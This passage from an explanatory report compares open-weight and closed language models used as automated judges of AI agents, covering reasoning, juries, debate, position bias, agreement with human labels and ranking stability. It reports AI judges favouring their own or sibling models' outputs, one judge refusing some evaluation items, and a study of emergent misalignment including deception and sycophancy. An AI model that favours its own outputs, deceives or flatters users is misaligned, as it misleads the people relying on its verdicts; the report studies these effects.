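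This explanation doesn't cover every result. Bi and colleagues hid the answers to their mathematics problems, yet switching on reasoning changed the combined accuracy of the 4B, 8B and 14B judges by only −2, +1 and 0 points, respectively. Their prompt already asked every judge to explain its verdict, so the judges did some reasoning even with the reasoning mode off.

Reasoning may also make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges with and without explanations for their verdicts. Most were less consistent without them. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency measures worsened by 52%, but a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

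The extra tokens require substantial compute on in-house hardware. In Zhang and colleagues' training and test data, reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens as judging without it, depending on the prompts. They trained a small network to select which items the judge should reason about. On items like those in the network's training data, this matched the accuracy of reasoning about every item with about half the compute.

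A support company could start with the simpler rule of having the judge reason first only when it has to work something out, such as whether the agent calculated a partial refund correctly. A one-word verdict should be enough when the judge only has to check a booking date against the date in the customer's request.

### Personas, juries and debates

Laddha and colleagues also tested whether adding a persona to the instructions would make five judges less accurate. The six personas were a highly critical academic, a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, and four that stressed practicality, logic, safety or helpfulness. With one-word verdicts, Qwen3 14B's accuracy varied by 0.08 points across the personas, and Phi-4's by 0.55. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% with the supportive teacher persona, because it began to pass wrong answers that came with reasonable-looking work.

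Reasoning made some judges more sensitive to the persona. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by about one percentage point across the personas when it gave one-word verdicts, but by almost twelve when it reasoned first. The strict persona lowered its accuracy the most, from 88% to 76%.

The stability of the best judges suggests that small differences in prompt wording matter little to them, at least when they have an official answer to compare against. It is weaker evidence that they would resist manipulation, because the personas were in the judge's own instructions, whereas a caller or an agent could put misleading text into the conversation that the judge is grading.

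Combining judges barely helped. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best judges and took the majority verdict. The best jury scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, or about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824. If three judges were each wrong on 10% of items and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. The juries gained so little that their members must have been wrong on nearly the same items. Faulty labels would have the same effect, because a jury that answers correctly is still marked wrong when the label is wrong.

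Debate between judges made the results worse. Three judges gave verdicts, read each other's reasons and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3 4B scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. When the three copies disagreed at first, the others persuaded an initially correct judge to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. The best debate between different models at the same token limit scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member alone.

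Debate can improve accuracy when judges don't have the official answers. Bi and colleagues had three versions of the same model, each with a different persona, debate the MATH answers. Combined accuracy rose from 70% to 83% for Qwen3 4B and from 69% to 87% for Qwen3 14B, which put the 14B debaters slightly ahead of a single 32B judge. The judges now had working to check, so one judge's objection could contain something useful to the others. However, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B got slightly worse, so a company would have to test debate on its own model before paying for the extra computation.

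### Rating conversations against larger open judges

Questions of quality often have no answer key. Laddha and colleagues had their sixteen judges rate replies to 80 two-turn conversations from MT-Bench on a scale of 1 to 5. They took the reference scores from two large open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which used the same prompt.

Phi-4, the best judge of right and wrong, ranked only ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, the same model further trained to reason before answering, ranked first with 0.57. The top seven models can all reason before answering. The prompt asked only for a rating, so an ordinary model could give a number immediately, while a reasoning model would reason through the conversation first. Asking Phi-4 to write out its reasons might therefore narrow the gap.

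Judges kept improving up to a larger size in this test. From 0.6B to 14B, the Qwen3 judges had correlations of −0.03, 0.27, 0.43, 0.47 and 0.55. With only 80 conversations, the last increase could be due to chance, but the overall rise is too large for that.

Raw agreement would not have shown most of these differences. Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with the large judges 70% of the time on whether a conversation deserved at least a 4, but its correlation was 0.02 because it gave most conversations similar scores.

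A high correlation with these references doesn't prove good judgement either. Both references are reasoning models, and one belongs to the Qwen family, so their scores may share biases with those of the top-ranked judges. When Laddha and colleagues compared the judges with human scores for 1,600 news summaries instead, Phi-4 came first with a correlation of 0.52 and Phi-4-Reasoning came fourth with 0.48. Scoring summaries is a different task from scoring conversations, but the result shows that Phi-4 can give sensible scores.

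Smaller judges can also be less consistent when judging quality. *JudgeSense* repeated identical prompts to Qwen3 judges on four tasks. The 8B judge's verdicts on coherence and on preference between answers varied too much for the benchmark to measure the effect of rewording the prompts. The 14B judge had this problem only on coherence, and the 32B judge had it on none of the four tasks.

### Why size barely matters in ListQA

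In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found that the judge's size had almost no effect. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular choreography award. A program splits each response into items and uses word overlap to pair each one with the most similar item in the reference list. The judge then marks one pair at a time as correct or incorrect. Each response's score, between 0 and 1, combines the share of its items that are correct with the share of the reference list that it includes.

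The usual judge is gpt-oss-120b. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored all of Claude Opus 4.6's responses with three smaller judges from the Qwen3.5 family:

| Judge | Claude's average score | Rank correlation with gpt-oss-120b | Average difference per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.354 | 0.972 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.345 | 0.966 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.362 | 0.973 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.346 | – | – |

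The 4B judge matched gpt-oss-120b as closely as the 27B judge did. Some of the remaining difference comes from randomness in gpt-oss-120b's own scores. When it graded each of Claude's responses five times at a temperature of 0.7, it gave the same score all five times for only 86% of them.

The task is simple enough for a small judge. The program has already found the right item to compare, both items are usually a name, date or title, and the judge is given the reference. A rule that accepted any pair with a word-overlap score of at least 0.5 agreed with human graders on 89.3% of items, compared with 92.8% for gpt-oss-120b. Judge size can only make a difference on the few pairs whose wording doesn't show whether they match, such as an abbreviation and its full form.

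The correlations are also higher than they would be if the scores were more evenly spread, because the judges agree on many easy cases. Each judge scored 38% to 40% of Claude's responses as zero, and many of those responses contained nothing any judge could have accepted.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored only one model's responses, so they haven't shown that small judges also produce nearly identical rankings of models, as they claim. On their leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.6 by only 0.004. Switching the judge from gpt-oss-120b to the 27B Qwen changed Opus 4.6's score by 0.016, so a company shouldn't compare scores from different judges.

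Even with a reference answer, a small judge isn't always good enough. Ruan and colleagues' small judges also had one, but did badly on court transcripts, where they had to compare differently worded accounts. How much the judge has to interpret therefore matters, as well as whether it has a reference answer.

The support company could therefore use a smaller judge if it gave the judge a checklist. Software would extract the city and dates from the booking record, and the judge would check whether each matches what the customer requested. With the customer's own words as the reference, a 4B or 8B judge has a reasonable chance of answering correctly. The company would still need a larger judge or a person to decide whether the agent should have asked for the dates before searching.

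## Comparisons with human judgement

Measured against human labels, the best open-weight judges do about as well as most proprietary ones. Small judges usually do worse, but how much worse depends on who did the labelling and what the labels record.

### Preferences and correct answers

Norman and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind in March and April 2026. They ran 13 closed and 8 open-weight judges on three sets of paired answers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The sets were MT-Bench, with 2,391 human preferences, including ties; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled for correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred answer and a rejected one.

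MT-Bench is the most direct test of human preference. For it, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare replies from six early chatbots. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to the original 13B LLaMA, so in many pairs one reply was probably much better than the other.

The table gives each judge's kappa with the labels. The last two columns show how often the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

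| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 19% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 8% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 9% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 13% | 38% |
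| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 4% | 2% |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 0.38 and 0.51. The closed judges average 0.45 and the open-weight ones 0.44. DeepSeek V3.2 ranks third overall, and Qwen3 8B beats both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. Sampling error is about ±0.03, and probably larger because all the replies answer the same 80 questions. These results give a company little reason to choose a closed judge to predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer.

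The judges differ far more on JudgeBench, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are clearly ahead. The open-weight models Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and gpt-oss-120b come next, all slightly above the other ten closed judges. The exact order in the middle is uncertain because JudgeBench has only 350 items.

A judge's age seems to explain more of the spread in scores than whether it is open-weight. The closed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B all came out in 2024, and all four scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Size alone didn't make up for age, since Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the newer Qwen3 8B.

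The table's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench is less fair than it looks. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning, or limited it to 128 tokens, in most of the models that can reason before answering. Their settings show no such restriction for gpt-oss-120b, which normally reasons, so its lead may come from extra reasoning. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.72 with reasoning off, which is more impressive than gpt-oss-120b's result. A company that can afford the extra tokens would leave reasoning on, and several of these judges might then do better.

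### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement is 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance. They write that with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa near 0.48.

With chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, rather than 0.48. Chance agreement would have to be 71% for kappa to be that low. The paper's claim that balanced labels raise chance agreement is also wrong, because they lower it.

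Ties probably account for much of the gap, because the raw agreement figure excludes them and kappa apparently doesn't. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of 65%, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

RewardBench has no ties, so we can use it to check this explanation. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with 94.4% of the RewardBench labels. If chance agreement is one half, its kappa should be 0.89, close to the 0.88 reported in the paper.

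The low kappas on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflect disagreement between judges and people about which pairs are too close to call. They aren't evidence that judges struggle to tell a good reply from a bad one. The disagreement matters most when comparing similar agents. The paper's advice to publish kappa alongside raw agreement helps only if both are calculated on the same items.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

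Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat each comparison three to five times at temperature zero. Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, but it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers swapped places, more than any other judge tested. On JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs, and only GPT-4o-mini did so more often.

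The two findings are compatible, because a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

Position bias is more a problem with small, cheap judges than with open-weight ones. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b changed 5% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped, fewer than GPT-5.4 did. Position bias also depends on the difficulty of the comparison. Llama 3.3 70B changed 8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on the harder JudgeBench, perhaps because position had more influence when the model couldn't identify the correct answer.

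The paper also gives a position bias index based on how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. Qwen3 8B has the worst score, 0.192, and Kimi K2.5 has one of the best, 0.004. But Kimi still changed its verdict on 10% of pairs. These changes went about equally in both directions, so they cancelled out in the index. Qwen's score is hard to explain from changed verdicts alone, since they can move the index by at most half their own rate. Ties may have affected the calculation. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and a company can measure it without labels.

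The usual remedy for position bias is to keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the two outputs are swapped, which would leave Qwen3 8B with 63% of the JudgeBench pairs. A judge that grades one output at a time can't have position bias, but it can still be consistently too generous.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two small local judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were consistent but not reliable. Each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100, following a written rubric. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the judges' scores.

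| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Signed bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The judge with more repeatable scores was less accurate. Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would leave their order just as poor. The two judges' scores correlated more with each other, at 0.53, than either judge's did with human scores.

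The correlation with human scores varied widely by subject. On factual questions it was 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen, but on writing it was only 0.16 and 0.13. On mathematics, Llama's correlation was close to zero (0.03), while Qwen's was 0.51. Each subject has only 60 answers, so these figures are rough.

The study's biggest limitation is that the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is far weaker than anything a company would deploy. The nine people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97, so the judges missed differences that were obvious to people. A modern agent's mistakes are more fluent and may be harder for both people and judges to spot. Both judges also date from 2024. The study is good evidence that a judge's repeatability is little proof of its accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how well a current 8B judge would grade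 customer calls.

### Which people set the standard

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. When the labels were categories, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o had the same average kappa, 0.28. When the labels were scores, GPT-4o had a somewhat higher average correlation, 0.50 against 0.43. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between these two models. Both had kappas of at least 0.80 on one set of instruction-following labels, and negative kappas on labels of whether a conversation was safe.

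Every model tested agreed more closely with human scores on text written by people than on text written by machines. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these models to grade an AI agent, whose output is machine-written. The models also matched non-experts' scores better than experts', but the two sets of scores came largely from different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain that result.

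Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, avoided this problem by using two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries: three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Six Qwen2.5 judges then rated the summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the average correlations.

| Qwen2.5 judge | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
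|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 7B | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 14B | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 32B | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Agreement with the experts rises with judge size, but the gains above 7B are small, much as in the comparisons with closed judges. Size makes no difference to agreement with the crowdworkers, so a company that had hired them would have concluded that every judge was useless and that a larger one would not help.

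Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the 32B judge did, so the judge's weakness can't explain its poor match with the crowd. The crowd's ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, so labels like these can't show which system is better, even when the labellers agree with each other.

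The experts had an advantage because they rated the summaries in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second. This probably raised their agreement. Narayanan claims only that the two groups measured different things, not that the experts were right.

Before using human labels to choose a judge, the support company could run a similar check by having its labellers grade calls from a good agent and a deliberately weakened one. If the labels don't separate the two agents, agreement with those labels is a poor reason to choose a judge for comparing agents.

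### The case for a 32B judge

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, recommend open-weight judges with at least 32B parameters. They started with 37 models and tested them on 534 items that each needed a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a reply encourages harm or contains personal information. They scored the judges by F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of items deserving a flag that it catches.

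Seven models were eliminated first because they could not reliably produce a simple structured format. Most of these had 1.5B parameters or fewer. The rest then judged a sample of about 30 items from each of the eight datasets. Models up to about 9B needed an F1 of 0.85 to stay in, while larger ones needed more than 0.90. Twelve models reached the final stage, and GPT-4o had the best result, 0.96.

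The evidence for a cutoff at 32B is fairly thin. Only five of the open-weight models were that large. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B (46.7B parameters), was eliminated because of its scores, and another because it was too slow. Qwen2.5 14B did well enough that Biskupski and Kleber recommend it by name. One person wrote all the labels, so a judge could score highly by matching that person's interpretation of a rule. A 32B judge is a sensible default, but the study gives no reason to rule out a good 14B one.

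A larger judge may be preferable when someone will read its explanations. Up to 98% of explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ-32B were of high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B. The smaller model's explanation sometimes didn't match its verdict, which could mislead a supervisor who relied on the explanation, even when the verdict was correct.

Local judges also have the practical advantage of having no outside content filter. In the study, such filters blocked inputs that looked harmful or illegal, so OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini couldn't complete the tests. However, Llama 3.3 70B still refused some items itself.

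### Where larger models stop improving

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on long reports about physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Specialists in each field wrote the criteria and marked whether each report met them. Other specialists agreed almost perfectly with a sample of 1,127 of these verdicts. The judges saw one report and one criterion at a time and answered yes or no.

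Agreement in the table is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Guessing scores about 50%. Three AI systems wrote the reports. The uneven bias column shows the difference between the most and the least that a judge overrated any of these systems, relative to the specialists.

| Judge | Agreement with specialists | Uneven bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7% | 6.2 points |
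| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2% | 7.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.2% | 10.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 4.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.0% | 5.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.5% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.3% | 2.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 77.5% | 1.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 77.3% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano (closed) | 67.9% | 13.8 points |
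| GPT-4.1-mini (closed) | 76.4% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 76.3% | 0.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 79.2% | 1.0 points |

In the Llama family, agreement rises by 27 points from 1B to 8B but by only 4 from 8B to 405B. Agreement is the same for the two gpt-oss models, even though one has six times as many parameters. Better training helped nearly as much as extra size, as Llama 3.3 70B almost matched the 405B model from the previous release. Agreement also levels off in the closed GPT-4.1 family, with no gain from mini to the full model.

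The bias column shows a weakness of small judges that is barely visible in the agreement column. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the specialists only about two points less often than the 70B model did, but its pass rate was 4.0 points too low for reports by OpenAI's o3 and 6.1 points too high for those by DeepSeek R1. A company using it to compare these two systems would get a result skewed by ten points in DeepSeek's favour.

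Wang and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as their standard judge. They had it reason at length about physics, chemistry and style, and briefly about everything else. With these settings, it tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 78.2% on their overall measure, which subtracts uneven bias from agreement. They chose the settings after seeing how each one did on the same items, so the tie slightly overstates how well gpt-oss-120b performs. Without this mix of settings, its best overall score was still close, at 76.7%.

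The exact version of a model can matter more than its size. The version of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the table answers directly and agreed with the specialists 75.5% of the time. Another version of the same size, built to reason before answering, agreed only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A result that low suggests unreadable or cut-off replies more than bad judgement, but either problem would leave a company that chose this version without a usable judge.

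### When the judge has a reference answer

Older small judges struggled to match human judgement even when they had a reference answer. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models grade short answers to trivia questions. Human graders agreed with each other on more than 98% of the answers. Llama 3 8B matched them more than 80% of the time, but scored only 0.59 on a measure similar to kappa. A simple program that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response scored 0.64. The only judges to score in the high 0.80s were GPT-4 Turbo and two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

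Qwen3-32B, a newer mid-sized judge, does well on a similar task. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses it to compare answers with a reference. On 300 answers, the judge matched the human labels 92.7% of the time and agreed with GPT-5.4 92.8% of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5.4 would have matched people better, because its own agreement with them could be anywhere from about 85% to nearly 100%. But the two judges disagreed on only about 7% of items, so switching between them could make only a small difference.

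### A local judge that matched GPT-4.1-mini

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers had to choose judges for a less clear-cut task, recognising eight kinds of misbehaviour that included deception and excessive agreement with the user.

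Of eight candidate judges compared with human labels on a development set, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest kappa, 0.74, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.68. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.62. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.61, no better than the 32B version at 0.63. The set had fewer than 200 items, so each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

Llama's lead disappeared on a second set of labels, where the average kappa across the eight behaviours was 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1-mini, again with margins of error of about 0.1. Part of Llama's advantage in the first test may have been luck, though the two tests also average the results differently. Llama was worse at recognising when a model had refused to answer, with a kappa of 0.75 on the development set, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini.

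The comparison leaves out many newer closed models because Domingues and colleagues calculate each score from the probabilities that the judge gives to every possible score. These probabilities carry more information than a single number. OpenAI's API returns at most five of them for its GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. A company that runs a judge locally can see all of them, so it can find the verdicts where different scores were almost equally likely and send those to a person.

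The two chosen judges agreed with each other far more than with people, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them across almost five million responses. The extra hard cases among the labelled responses do not seem to explain the gap, because the kappas with people fell further, to 0.59 for Llama and 0.53 for GPT-4.1-mini, when Domingues and colleagues reweighted the development set to match the full mix of responses. These reweighted figures are imprecise, because a few items carry most of the weight. Even so, a company that replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Llama for this task would see few verdicts change, and would probably keep most of the old judge's mistakes.

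## Whether changing the judge changes which system wins

A company that grades conversations to choose between two agents cares about the totals, not individual verdicts. A local judge can disagree with a proprietary one on many verdicts and still pick the same agent, as long as its mistakes affect both agents about equally.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose agent A handles 80% of calls correctly and agent B handles 75%. One judge gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random, passing some bad calls and failing some good ones. A second judge assesses all of A's calls correctly but wrongly passes 8% of B's calls because B is polite.

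| | True rate | Random judge | One-sided judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Agent B | 75% | 67.5% | 83% |
| Wrong verdicts | – | 15% | 4% |

The random judge makes almost four times as many mistakes but still picks the right agent. It passes 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of A's calls, and the same calculation gives 67.5% for B. In general, a random error rate of e multiplies the gap between two agents by 1 − 2e, so the 5-point gap here shrinks to 3.5 points.

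More data makes up for the smaller gap with the random judge. The difference between A and B exceeds its 95% margin of error at about 530 calls per agent with perfect labels and about 1,330 with the random judge. More data doesn't help with the one-sided judge, because it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

A judge can also be too strict with both agents. If it fails an extra 6% of each agent's calls, both pass rates fall by six points and A still wins.

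### Five closed judges, five sets of verdicts

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much rankings change when the judge does. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that runs "battles" in which a user sends a request to two anonymous models and picks the better reply. Their sample had 4,000 battles between nine models from 2025. Five closed judges compared the same replies in both orders, and if a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim counted it as a tie.

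Han and Kim preregistered their predictions and analysis before collecting the judges' verdicts. They expected the judges to disagree with voters on single battles, with a median kappa below 0.6, but to rank the models much as voters did, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. Only the first prediction held. The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in a different order, out of 36 |
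|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas somewhat understate how well the judges agreed with voters. Han and Kim left out battles that the voter called a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles. If the left and right replies won about equally often, the judges agreed with the voter in roughly 54% to 70% of the battles where they chose a winner.

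The judges' different rankings are the bigger problem. Flash-Lite orders 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters and Luna orders 15 differently, so the two judges disagree with each other on at least 13. A company that switched between these two closed judges would get a different winner in more than a third of these comparisons.

The study doesn't show how an open-weight judge would have done. The registered design included one, but Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges, because they didn't open the extra hosting account it needed. The study does show that closed judges are not a uniform standard for measuring an open-weight judge.

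### Whose models the judges favoured

Sonnet and Haiku had similar kappas, but Sonnet put three times as many pairs in a different order. The difference probably comes from which models their errors favoured.

Opus gave Anthropic's models a win rate 10 points higher than the voters did, counting a tie as half a win. Sonnet gave them a rate 7 points higher, and Luna, an OpenAI model, gave them one 24 points higher. The voters ranked Anthropic's three models in the bottom three, so all three judges were raising the win rate of weak competitors. Opus and Sonnet ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

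Haiku and Flash-Lite also had strong preferences. Both favoured models from Google and OpenAI, which held the top four places, and marked down Anthropic's. Their bias mostly widened gaps already present in the votes. Flash-Lite's 16-point preference for Google models might have seriously distorted its ranking if those models had been weak, so its high tau may be partly due to the choice of competitors.

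Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice with 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the 23 pairs on which Han and Kim tested this. Extra verdicts didn't make the other judges reliable. Luna still failed on 16 of the 23 pairs with up to 100 verdicts.

These results don't prove that Haiku is a better judge than Opus. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they didn't test this. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain much of its poor result.

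### What a second judge adds

A company without human labels might rerun its comparison using a judge from another provider and trust the result if both judges pick the same winner. Han and Kim tested this approach on the 23 pairs where the votes showed a clear winner, using the cheapest judge from each of three providers.

| Judge | Pairs with a clear winner | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
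| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring judges to agree raised the share of correct winners from 80% to 90%. The entire gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't improve accuracy, because both were wrong about the same pair of systems. A company that started with Haiku and added Luna would have lost 15 of its 23 conclusions, and the remaining eight would have been no more reliable than Haiku's alone.

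When two judges agree, the company also can't tell whether both are good or only one is. Frequent disagreement is more useful because it indicates that at least one judge doesn't suit the task, though not which one.

Adding more judges doesn't settle which system is better either. In September 2026 Arena, which runs the voting site, published an analysis called *Self-Preference of AI Judges*. As Han and Kim describe it, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Most favoured their own replies and those of sibling models, and they agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

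That figure compares the judges with one person's vote, so it doesn't necessarily mean the judges chose badly. If 60.6% of users would prefer the judges' choice in each comparison, then the judges picked the more popular reply every time and no judge could have scored higher. But the judges could equally share a taste that most users lack, and single votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

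Han and Kim's data suggest that a good part of the judges' shared disagreement with voters comes from individual taste. In battles where each of their three cheap judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were unrelated. But over whole pairs of models, where individual voters' tastes average out, all three judges picked the wrong winner in only one pair of 23.

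### Open-weight judges that kept the order

In *GPBam*, three open-weight judges graded law essays by 32 models on 81 cases. The judges agreed much more closely on how the models ranked than on single essays. The rank correlation between any two judges was 0.78 to 0.81 for single essays and 0.95 to 0.99 for each model's average score over its 81 essays. This increase would be expected if much of the disagreement on single essays is random, because averaging reduces random differences.

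Claude Opus 5, a closed model, scored 21 of the essays as an outside check. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the panel's median and 0.65 to 0.92 with the individual judges. The judges correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.83, so Opus agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. But it was harsher on the better essays. When the panel's score rose by 10 points, Opus's rose by only 5.6 on average, apparently because it penalised invented statutes and reversed conclusions more heavily.

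A judge's scores can correlate highly with other judges' scores and still be very wrong about one system. In the published averages, gpt-oss-120b ranks about eighth of 32 when it grades its own essays, nineteenth when the Qwen judge grades them and twentieth when the DeepSeek judge does. Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that gpt-oss-120b favours its own chatbot replies, but it seems to favour its own essays here. The panel's median ranks it seventeenth, so using three judges from different developers removed most of the effect.

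*GPBam* also estimates how much this kind of favouritism moved the panel's scores. Correcting for it lowers the three judges' own scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and the scores of other models from the same developers by at most 0.6. The order of the 32 models doesn't change, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead over the larger Qwen3.5-397B falls from 2.3 points to 0.2, so a judge's small lead over a rival can be almost entirely due to favouritism.

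In another benchmark, a much more one-sided disagreement between judges did little harm. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks from real research projects, such as repairing a training script, and scored the results with yes-or-no checklists. Two judges from Chinese developers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, scored the same part of the benchmark and agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist verdicts (kappa 0.72). DeepSeek was the stricter judge in 648 of the 715 disagreements (91%), failing an item that Qwen passed.

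Even so, on the 20 tasks that Lin and colleagues used to compare rankings, the two judges' rankings of the seven models had a correlation of 0.96, which means that only one pair of adjacent models swapped places. DeepSeek was stricter, but it must have been about equally strict with all seven models. Rankings were a little less stable when a model got credit only for passing every item on a task's checklist. The average correlation across three judges was 0.90 under that rule, compared with 0.95 when models were scored by the share of items passed, presumably because one stricter verdict can fail a whole task.

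### Why some rankings survive and others don't

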